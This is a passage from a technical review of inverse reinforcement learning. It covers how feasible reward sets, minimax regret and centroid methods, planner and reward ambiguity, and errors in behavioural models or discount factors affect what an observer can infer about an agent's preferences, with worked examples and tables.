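up to logarithmic factors, and exploration can take up to about S times as many. By this bound, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data by 32. The number ξ measures slack: some reward function must satisfy every constraint with at least ξ to spare. This condition excludes any demonstrator whom the observer assumes to be exactly optimal, since no reward function can give a demonstrator a loss below zero.

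The experiment has an imaginary driver, Alice, on a three-lane road where each position holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left over five steps, and the true answer is 0.39. The researchers generated one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three comparisons of recordings, all consistent with her values.

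After 1,200 iterations, Rob-ReL's interval for the difference ran from −0.62 to 1.02. It returned an estimate of 0.2 with an uninformativeness of 0.82, and the actual error was 0.19. An estimate based on an arbitrary member of the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. But the interval includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers. The researchers supplied the exact policies and transitions, so the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't test how well it performs with limited data.

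### Worst cases need limits

The minimax approach has a problem when the feasible set is unbounded. Suppose we program a machine to act for the softmax agent in the two-state world after someone has swapped the buttons, and we judge it only by the rewards it earns. The machine starts in A. It can press "move" and stay in A, go to B and stay there, or alternate between the two. Let D again be the agent's V(B) − V(A) before the swap. Going to B and staying there earns 18D − 13.86 more than staying in A, so it is better if D is above 0.77. The table shows the worst regret of each plan under different limits on the rewards.

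| Limits on each reward | Remain in A | Go to B | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 10.4 |
| −10 to 10 | 189 | 190 | 100 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Without limits, the rule can't distinguish between the plans. With limits, it favours alternating, even though alternating is a best plan only if D is exactly 0.77, when all three plans are equally good. Alternating is a hedge, like action c in the earlier example.

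Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give a similar example of infinite worst-case regret for an optimal demonstrator. They add that the minimax policy can be overly conservative and is generally hard to compute, so they average over the reward functions instead.

### Averaging over the set

The total reward of a policy is linear in the rewards, so the policy with the smallest average regret over a set of reward functions is the one that earns the most under their average. The machine needs only the mean of D's distribution to find this policy.

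An average also needs a bounded set, and the obvious one contains every reward function whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir gave these reward functions equal weight in their 2007 work on Bayesian IRL. Lazzati and Metelli show that this seemingly neutral prior favours some behaviours over others before anyone has observed the agent. In their example, an agent can remain in one state or move permanently to another, where it can press either of two buttons. If γ is close to 1, leaving is optimal whenever either button gives a higher reward than remaining, which has probability 2/3 under this prior.

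Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the state values and of the agent's losses from deviating once. For an optimal agent, they also adjust the limit on the values for each policy, so that every deterministic policy is optimal under the same volume of reward functions. Softmax policies also have equal volumes of compatible reward functions if every action has at least a stated minimum probability. They then average the reward functions that fit the behaviour and lie within these limits, weighting them equally by volume, which gives the centroid of that region.

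For a maximum-entropy agent with λ = 1, each member of the feasible set is log π(a | s) plus a shaping term that depends on V. The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so V averages to zero and the set's centroid is log π(a | s). For an optimal agent, V also averages to zero, and every action the agent doesn't take has the same average penalty. After rescaling, the centroid gives 1 to the agent's action in each state it visits and 0 to the other actions there. In unvisited states, every action gets the same reward. An observer can calculate these centroids without knowing the transitions. For an optimal agent, the observer can recover the centroid exactly from recordings that include every state the agent visits.

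Planning with the centroid gives an optimal policy in the old environment. In a new one, the centroid policy tends to repeat the demonstrator's actions. The simulations use two 10 × 10 grids, and in the second, each arrow button moves the agent the opposite way. One demonstrator moves right for a few steps and then stops, while another chooses at random with unequal probabilities. In both cases, the centroid policy closely resembled a policy designed to match how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. The main difference was that the centroid policy weighted all visited states equally, while the matching policy gave more weight to those the demonstrator visited most.

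These simulations show what the method does but don't compare it with what a demonstrator with known rewards would want. In the swapped two-state world, the centroid sets D to zero, so the machine remains in A. If the agent cares only about which state it is in, staying there loses 13.86 compared with going to B. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine had already considered log π as a reward function, and added assumptions because it could fail in new environments.

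### The choices inside common methods

The entropy in maximum-entropy IRL determines how an agent with a given reward function behaves, but not which reward function an algorithm returns from those that fit the observed behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli note that in these algorithms the choice depends on the optimiser.

The optimiser's starting point can then determine which reward function is chosen. Suppose a program stores a separate number for each reward and adjusts these numbers by gradient steps to make the observed choices more likely. Potential shaping never changes how likely those choices are, so no step moves in a shaping direction. If the program finds a perfect fit, it ends at the member of the set closest to where it started. In the two-state world, starting from zero leads to D = 0.69, and a different starting point can lead to any other value.

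In Bayesian IRL, the choice of reward function depends on an explicit prior and loss. Under squared-error loss, the best reward function to report is the posterior mean. Some later versions report the most probable reward function, but with a flat prior and unlimited data, all members of the set within the prior's limits are equally probable, so the one reported again depends on the optimiser.

The table shows how often each selected reward function implies that the softmax agent will press "stay" in A after the swap.

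| How the reward function is selected | D | "Stay" in A |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, gradient steps from zero | 0.69 | 46% |
| Bayesian mean, rewards uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.70 | 47% |
| Centroid with limits on values | 0 | 20% |

The first two figures are close because both methods favour small rewards, not because the data support them.

### Objections

Critics of minimax rules point out that the worst case may be very implausible. The largest regrets in the swapped world come from reward functions at the edge of the permitted range. An observer who has a reason to reject these functions can exclude them with a restriction. For example, the earlier limit of 0.5 on the difference between the two buttons' rewards keeps D above 0.77, so going to B is best under every remaining reward function and its worst regret is zero. If the observer finds some reward functions unlikely but can't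 exclude them, a prior expresses that opinion better. Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik proposed a compromise in 2020 that uses a prior but lets the planner give extra weight to bad outcomes.

A different weakness of averages is that "equally likely" depends on how one describes the unknown. Suppose the alternative to (5, 0) is (0, 4.5) instead of (0, 4). If all values of θ1 from 1/3 to 2/3 are equally likely, (5, 0) is worth 2.5 on average and (0, 4.5) is worth 2.25. But the same set can be described by the ratio θ2/θ1, which ranges from 1/2 to 2. If all ratios are equally likely, the averages are 2.31 and 2.42, so (0, 4.5) becomes the better choice. Minimax regret is the same under both descriptions, because describing the set differently does not change the largest regret.

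Lazzati and Metelli reply that their weighting is justified because it treats all behaviours equally, and that they use it as a mathematical tool without claiming that real rewards follow it. However, they also show that this equal treatment may not carry over to the new environment, where the policy has to work. Someone who knows something about the agent would do better to put that knowledge into the prior.

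Neither approach protects against an error in the set. If the person's choice of (3, 1) over (1, 2) was a mistake, θ1 could be as low as zero, and the advantage of (5, 0) could be anything from −4 to 2. Minimax regret would then select (0, 4), and the earlier guarantee that the regret of (5, 0) is at most 1 would be false. Such errors are likely in practice. Skalse and Abate write in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that the true relationship between people's preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard behavioural models.

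An observer can respond by weakening the assumptions, for example by assuming that a demonstrator is nearly optimal instead of optimal. The set then grows, and the uninformativeness rises or stays the same. According to Lazzati and Metelli, a stricter assumption reduces the loss the observer can calculate but may increase the loss from being wrong about the agent, which the observer can't calculate. They conclude that the data alone can't support the intended use if no believable assumption makes the uninformativeness small enough.

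## When the model of behaviour is wrong

A chess player who loses every game may be bad at chess or may be trying to lose, and the moves alone don't show which. To infer what the player wants, an observer has to assume something about how well the player chooses moves to achieve it. Every feasible reward set depends on such an assumption. The assumption in earlier sections was that the agent acts optimally, nearly optimally or with softmax noise. If it is false, the set may exclude the agent's true rewards.

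### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming a behavioural model. They define a planner as a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Suppose the agent in the two-state world always moves in A and always stays in B. All the pairs in the table produce this behaviour.

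| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 1 for staying in B, 0 otherwise |
| Minimises total reward | −1 for staying in B, 0 otherwise |
| Maximises immediate reward only | 1 for moving in A or staying in B, 0 otherwise |
| Moves in A and stays in B whatever the rewards are | Any, including 0 everywhere |

The last row proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner that ignores its rewards can be paired with any reward function. Behaviour therefore identifies at most a set of pairs of planners and reward functions, and unless the planner is restricted, every reward function appears in that set.

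Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem, because in every possible environment a planner that minimises −r acts exactly like one that maximises r.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose a helper follows some policy without knowing whether the agent's reward function is r or −r. The helper's regret under r is the best achievable total minus the helper's total. Under −r, it is the helper's total minus the worst achievable total. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst totals, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

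### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour, a natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair.

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
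2. Given the policy, a short program can write down the planner that always follows it and add a reward of zero. This pair is therefore almost as simple as any pair can be. The same holds for the planner that maximises immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does.
3. Given any pair, a short program can reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner reverse it back. An explanation with reward r and its opposite with reward −r are therefore about equally complex.

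How short a description is depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the correct pair could have a one-character description in a language designed for the purpose, and that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

A few extra characters could still matter, because if each additional bit halves a pair's prior probability, ten additional bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. A simplicity prior might therefore favour the maximiser over the minimiser, but the size of the advantage would depend on the language, and no observation of behaviour would change it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that discusses the argument, compares this to two physical theories that make identical predictions. Observation never changes their relative probability either, but for practical purposes either theory will do. The choice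 between rewards has practical consequences, since helping an agent with reward r and helping one with −r require opposite actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to describe a person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It would also depend on who is judging, since Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. They present this as a conjecture, and the problem of telling r from −r remains even if it is false.

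### Three replies

One response is to restrict which planners are considered. For example, researchers who study particular biases may assume that a person plans only a few steps ahead, then infer both the number of steps and the rewards. A weaker assumption is that the agent takes its best action more often than any other, which rules out an agent that minimises its reward. But this also rules out a person who usually gives in to temptation, and the person's choices can't show whether the assumption is true. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team found significant practical challenges with this approach.

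Another reply is to use evidence other than choices, such as what people say they regret. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework speaking is also an action, so a planner that minimises reward could produce the same words. "I wish I hadn't done that" is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that people usually regret what was bad for them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about who is behaving irrationally. However, a person's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so taking those judgements at face value does not fully solve the problem.

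The observer can also accept a larger set by listing several planners and combining their feasible reward sets. This is safer than relying on one planner, provided that the true one is on the list. But the list must still exclude many planners. If it includes both the maximiser and the minimiser, then for every reward function r that fits the behaviour under the maximiser, −r fits it under the minimiser. If r ranks one policy above another, −r ranks it below, so the combined set can't establish which policy is better.

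### Errors that do no harm

Most researchers choose the first reply and assume a standard behavioural model, knowing that it is only roughly right. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred rewards become misleading. Let f be the rule that the observer assumes and g the rule that the agent follows. The agent's true reward function is R*, so the observer sees the policy g(R*) and finds a reward function R with f(R) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate say that f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

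- whatever the true reward function is, every R that the observer could find is equivalent to it for the intended purpose;
- f can produce every policy that g can produce;
- f would be informative enough for the purpose if it were true;
- f and g are different.

The second condition ensures that the observer always finds some reward function that fits. The third excludes cases in which two faulty models happen to compensate for each other. Skalse and Abate count reward functions as "equivalent" if they have the same optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors each model tolerates when the observer knows γ and the transitions.

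| Assumed model | Same ranking of all policies | Same optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong noise scale λ | Any form of noise, if the agent takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often |
| Maximum entropy | Wrong λ | Wrong λ, and other errors that have no simple description |
| Optimal | None | None |

A wrong noise scale is harmless because it changes the inferred rewards only by rescaling, shaping and redistribution, none of which affects the ranking of policies.

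The form of the noise matters more. If an agent picks the worse of two actions 20% of the time, however much is at stake, an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choices will misjudge how much better the other action is. The observer still identifies the better action in each state and can therefore find an optimal policy, but can't rely on the inferred rewards to compare two policies that each make some mistakes.

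Assuming that the agent behaves optimally leaves no such room for error, even when the observer assumes that the agent takes every optimal action. If the agent deviates from this in a way that another reward function would explain, the observer infers that reward function instead, and its optimal policies differ from those of the agent's own reward function.

Even confusing the two kinds of softmax agent can lead an observer to the wrong conclusion about reward. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Another gives no reward and leads to a room with ten buttons, each of which also gives no reward and ends the task. A maximum-entropy agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 values having ten options in the room at 0.9 × log 10 = 2.07, so it chooses the room about 74% of the time. An observer who assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that the room is the better option,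 although it contains no reward.

### Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove that if the guarantee has to hold for every possible reward function, none of the three standard models tolerates even a small error in γ or the transition probabilities. For γ, the proof requires that actions affect the next state in at least one state. The two-state world shows why these errors matter.

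Suppose the softmax agent, which moves on 80% of its visits to A and stays on 80% of its visits to B, has γ = 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.8. The reward functions that fit the behaviour under the wrong assumption are

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − 0.8 V(s′)

for any choice of V. If we add up these rewards using the correct discount factor, 0.9, the values of successive states no longer cancel. Each step leaves behind 0.1 V(s′). For an agent that remains in B, these leftovers add up to 0.1 × 10 × V(B), or V(B), and for one that remains in A they add up to V(A). The advantage of going to B and staying there over remaining in A is therefore

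13.86 + V(B) − V(A)

Every reward function that fits the observed behaviour gives an advantage of 13.86 when γ is correct, but the advantage can be any number when γ is wrong. In the second case, if V(B) − V(A) is below −13.86, remaining in A is better under the inferred rewards.

Planning with the observer's discount factor instead doesn't help. At γ = 0.8, going to B is better by 6.93 under every one of the observer's candidates. But under the agent's true rewards, the advantage is 6.93 − 0.5 × (V(B) − V(A)), where V is now the agent's value function. If V(B) − V(A) is above 13.86, going to B is actually worse, and all the candidates are wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no rule for choosing among the candidates restores the guarantee.

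The theorem covers arbitrarily small errors because it allows arbitrarily large rewards. If the observer assumed γ = 0.89, the advantage would be 13.86 + 0.1 × (V(B) − V(A)), and the difference in value would have to exceed 138 to reverse it. An observer who can justify a limit on the size of the rewards can therefore tolerate small errors in γ or in the transition probabilities.

The observer may also be wrong about what the agent could do. If a shop has run out of chocolate ice cream, a customer who buys vanilla may still prefer chocolate. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied such errors in 2020, and Skalse and Abate report that the errors can be catastrophic.

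### Measuring the error in the rewards

The two standards above don't distinguish small errors from large ones. The ordinary straight-line distance between reward functions doesn't do so reliably either, because it can be large when two agents want the same things and tiny when they want opposite things. Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC, which stands for "standardised reward comparison". The version they use as their standard works as follows:

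1. It removes shaping and redistribution by replacing each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in these ways.
2. It divides each result by its length, which removes differences of scale.
3. It takes half the straight-line distance between the two, so the answer lies between 0 and 1.

For an agent that chooses among three options, the first step just subtracts the average reward. The table compares three reward functions with (3, 2, 0).

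| Reward function | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (300, 200, 0) | 357 | 0 |
| (3, 0, 2) | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| (0, 1, 3) | 4.4 | 1 |

A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance also bounds the loss from using the wrong reward function. Suppose a change of policy scores no worse under the wrong reward function. The most true reward it can lose, as a share of the range from the worst policy to the best, is between two constant multiples of the distance, so a large distance means that the worst-case loss is also large.

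With this measure, a wrong noise scale produces an error of 0. Even a small mistake in the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities rules out any guarantee that the error is below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the standardised reward functions, which Skalse and Abate regard as very large.

They find a similar problem with small errors in the observed policy. A softmax agent with λ = 1 chooses x over y 50.25% of the time if x is worth 0.01 more, and 49.75% of the time if x is worth 0.01 less. An observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point could therefore mistake one agent for another with the opposite preference. Every continuous behavioural model has this weakness, but the proof relies on agents that are nearly indifferent between the options. If the observer knows that the options differ in value by at least 1, the agent must choose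 x at least 73% or at most 27% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can't cause this confusion.

These results all describe worst cases, and experiments may be less discouraging. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, who simulated IRL with a range of human biases. Wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

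### Agents whose preferences change with time

The standard models all assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Many behavioural studies find that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so preferences can reverse as a reward comes closer.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so buying the membership, exercising and enjoying the results is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. The agent prefers this to going home. But once it has the membership, exercising and enjoying the results is worth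 −16 + 15 = −1, and the agent would rather go home.

The best policy here is not obvious. An agent that can bind itself will buy the membership and exercise. One that foresees its change of mind won't buy, and one that doesn't foresee it will buy and then go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals, so a model with any other kind needs an assumption about how the agent handles them. Skalse and Abate formulate three such models, which extend Boltzmann-rational choice to any discount function. They find that under these models IRL generally can't recover enough about the rewards to identify the optimal policy. This problem is ambiguity rather than misspecification, because it remains even when the observer knows how the agent discounts. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with exponential discounting, IRL can identify the optimal policies in the original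 environment.

Suppose an observer wrongly assumes exponential discounting, knows that going home is worth 0, and sees the agent buy the membership and go home. An optimal agent with exponential discounting would only do this if buying were worth at least 0, so the observer concludes that the agent doesn't mind paying for a membership it never uses. The feasible set is not empty, but it excludes the true reward of −1.

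### Empty sets and misleadingly small ones

Econometricians face the same risk with any identified set. In the earlier example of a person choosing between options with two attributes, the first two choices put the weight θ1 between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the true weight is 0.6, but the person then mistakenly chooses another option over (4, 2). An observer who assumes that this choice was correct gets one of the following sets.

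| Mistaken choice over (4, 2) | What it implies | Identified set for θ1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | θ1 ≤ 0.5 | 0.333 to 0.5 |
| (1, 3.6) | θ1 ≤ 0.348 | 0.333 to 0.348 |
| (1, 3.5) | θ1 ≤ 0.333 | 0.333 only |
| (1, 3) | θ1 ≤ 0.25 | Empty |

None of the sets contains 0.6, but the observer can tell that something is wrong only from the last one. In the third row, θ1 even appears to be point identified. The set shrinks as a false restriction comes closer to contradicting the others, and becomes empty only when it does contradict them. A narrow set may therefore mean that the data are very informative or that the model is close to failing, and the observer can't tell which from its width. Isaiah Andrews and Soonwoo Kwon warn that confidence intervals can be misleadingly short for the same reason.

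A specification test checks whether the set is empty after allowing for sampling error. The researcher finds the parameter value that violates the restrictions least and tests whether sampling error could explain the remaining violation. With enough data, this test would detect the problem in the last row but not the problems in the other three.

When a test rejects the model, the researcher can relax the assumptions until some value fits. In the last row, suppose the person may lose up to ε on each choice. The smallest ε that works is 1/7 (about 0.14), which leaves only θ1 = 2/7 (about 0.29). But using the same ε for every choice treats them all as equally doubtful. Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier, working on instrumental-variable models, proposed considering every combination of relaxations that is just large enough for some value to fit, and reporting all the resulting values. Here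 that gives the interval from 1/4 to 1/3.

Both answers still exclude the true value, 0.6, because the smallest error that would explain the data may be smaller than the one that occurred. The person's mistake caused a loss of 1.4, ten times the smallest ε. If the researcher allowed losses of that size, the set would run from 0 to 0.6 and include the true value.

Sensitivity analysis can be used even when no contradiction has been found. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, by Timothy Christensen and Benjamin Connault, computes the range of a prediction as the distribution of the hidden shocks varies around the assumed one. A simplified version compares two distributions. Suppose an agent that ignores the future chooses between two options, and someone adds a bonus of 1 to the less popular one. The table shows how often the agent is then predicted to choose that option.

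| Frequency before the bonus | Gumbel shocks | Normal shocks with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.56% |

Changing the distribution hardly affects the prediction for the common option but doubles the one for the rare option. With no restriction on the distribution, the prediction for the common option could be almost anything from 20% to 100%. The researcher therefore has to decide how far the distribution may vary, or report how far it would have to vary to change the conclusion.

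### Which remedies carry over to rewards

Specification tests cannot detect a wrong model of behaviour from the basic reward sets, because those sets are never empty. Testing becomes possible only if the observer adds an assumption that behaviour could contradict, such as that the rewards stay the same in a second environment.

Even then, the test can miss a serious error. In the swapped two-state world, the two probabilities of pressing "stay" must sum to 100% whatever the value of γ. Suppose these probabilities are 70% in A and 30% in B, with r(A, stay) set to 0.

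| Assumed γ | r(A, move) | r(B, stay) | r(B, move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 1.51 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 2.50 | 2.23 |

Both rows fit the data from both environments perfectly. If γ is really 0.9, an observer who assumes 0.5 will report a single reward function, apart from the usual constant, and greatly overstate how much the agent prefers B. Larger worlds allow stronger tests of the assumed γ. With ten states and four actions, two environments provide 60 independent probabilities. Fixing the constant leaves 39 unknown rewards, so there are 21 conditions to check. A wrong γ would usually violate some of them.

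Relaxing assumptions also works for feasible reward sets when they can be empty. For example, if the probabilities after the swap are 70% and 50%, the smallest change that reconciles the data is about 0.21 in each reward between the two environments. An observer can report this figure and judge whether such a change is believable. The observer could also use Masten and Poirier's approach to compare this relaxation with others, such as letting the agent misunderstand the rewiring, but nobody appears to have applied that approach to feasible reward sets. The limits on demonstrators' losses are also a relaxation.

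Sensitivity analysis over shocks carries over most directly, since econometricians have already bounded rewards without assuming a shock distribution. Nobody appears to have done this for the large state spaces and flexible reward models common in machine learning. It would also help only with errors in the assumed form of the noise. The gym member goes home every time, and a change of preference describes that habit better than any distribution of random shocks centred on zero.

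To account for systematic errors like this one, the observer would have to vary the planner itself, for example by combining the reward sets for exponential and hyperbolic agents over a range of γ and k. Some algorithms infer a particular bias along with the rewards, but they usually return a single best explanation or a posterior distribution, not the whole set. Skalse and Abate leave to future work how robust the standard models are to hyperbolic discounting and loss aversion.
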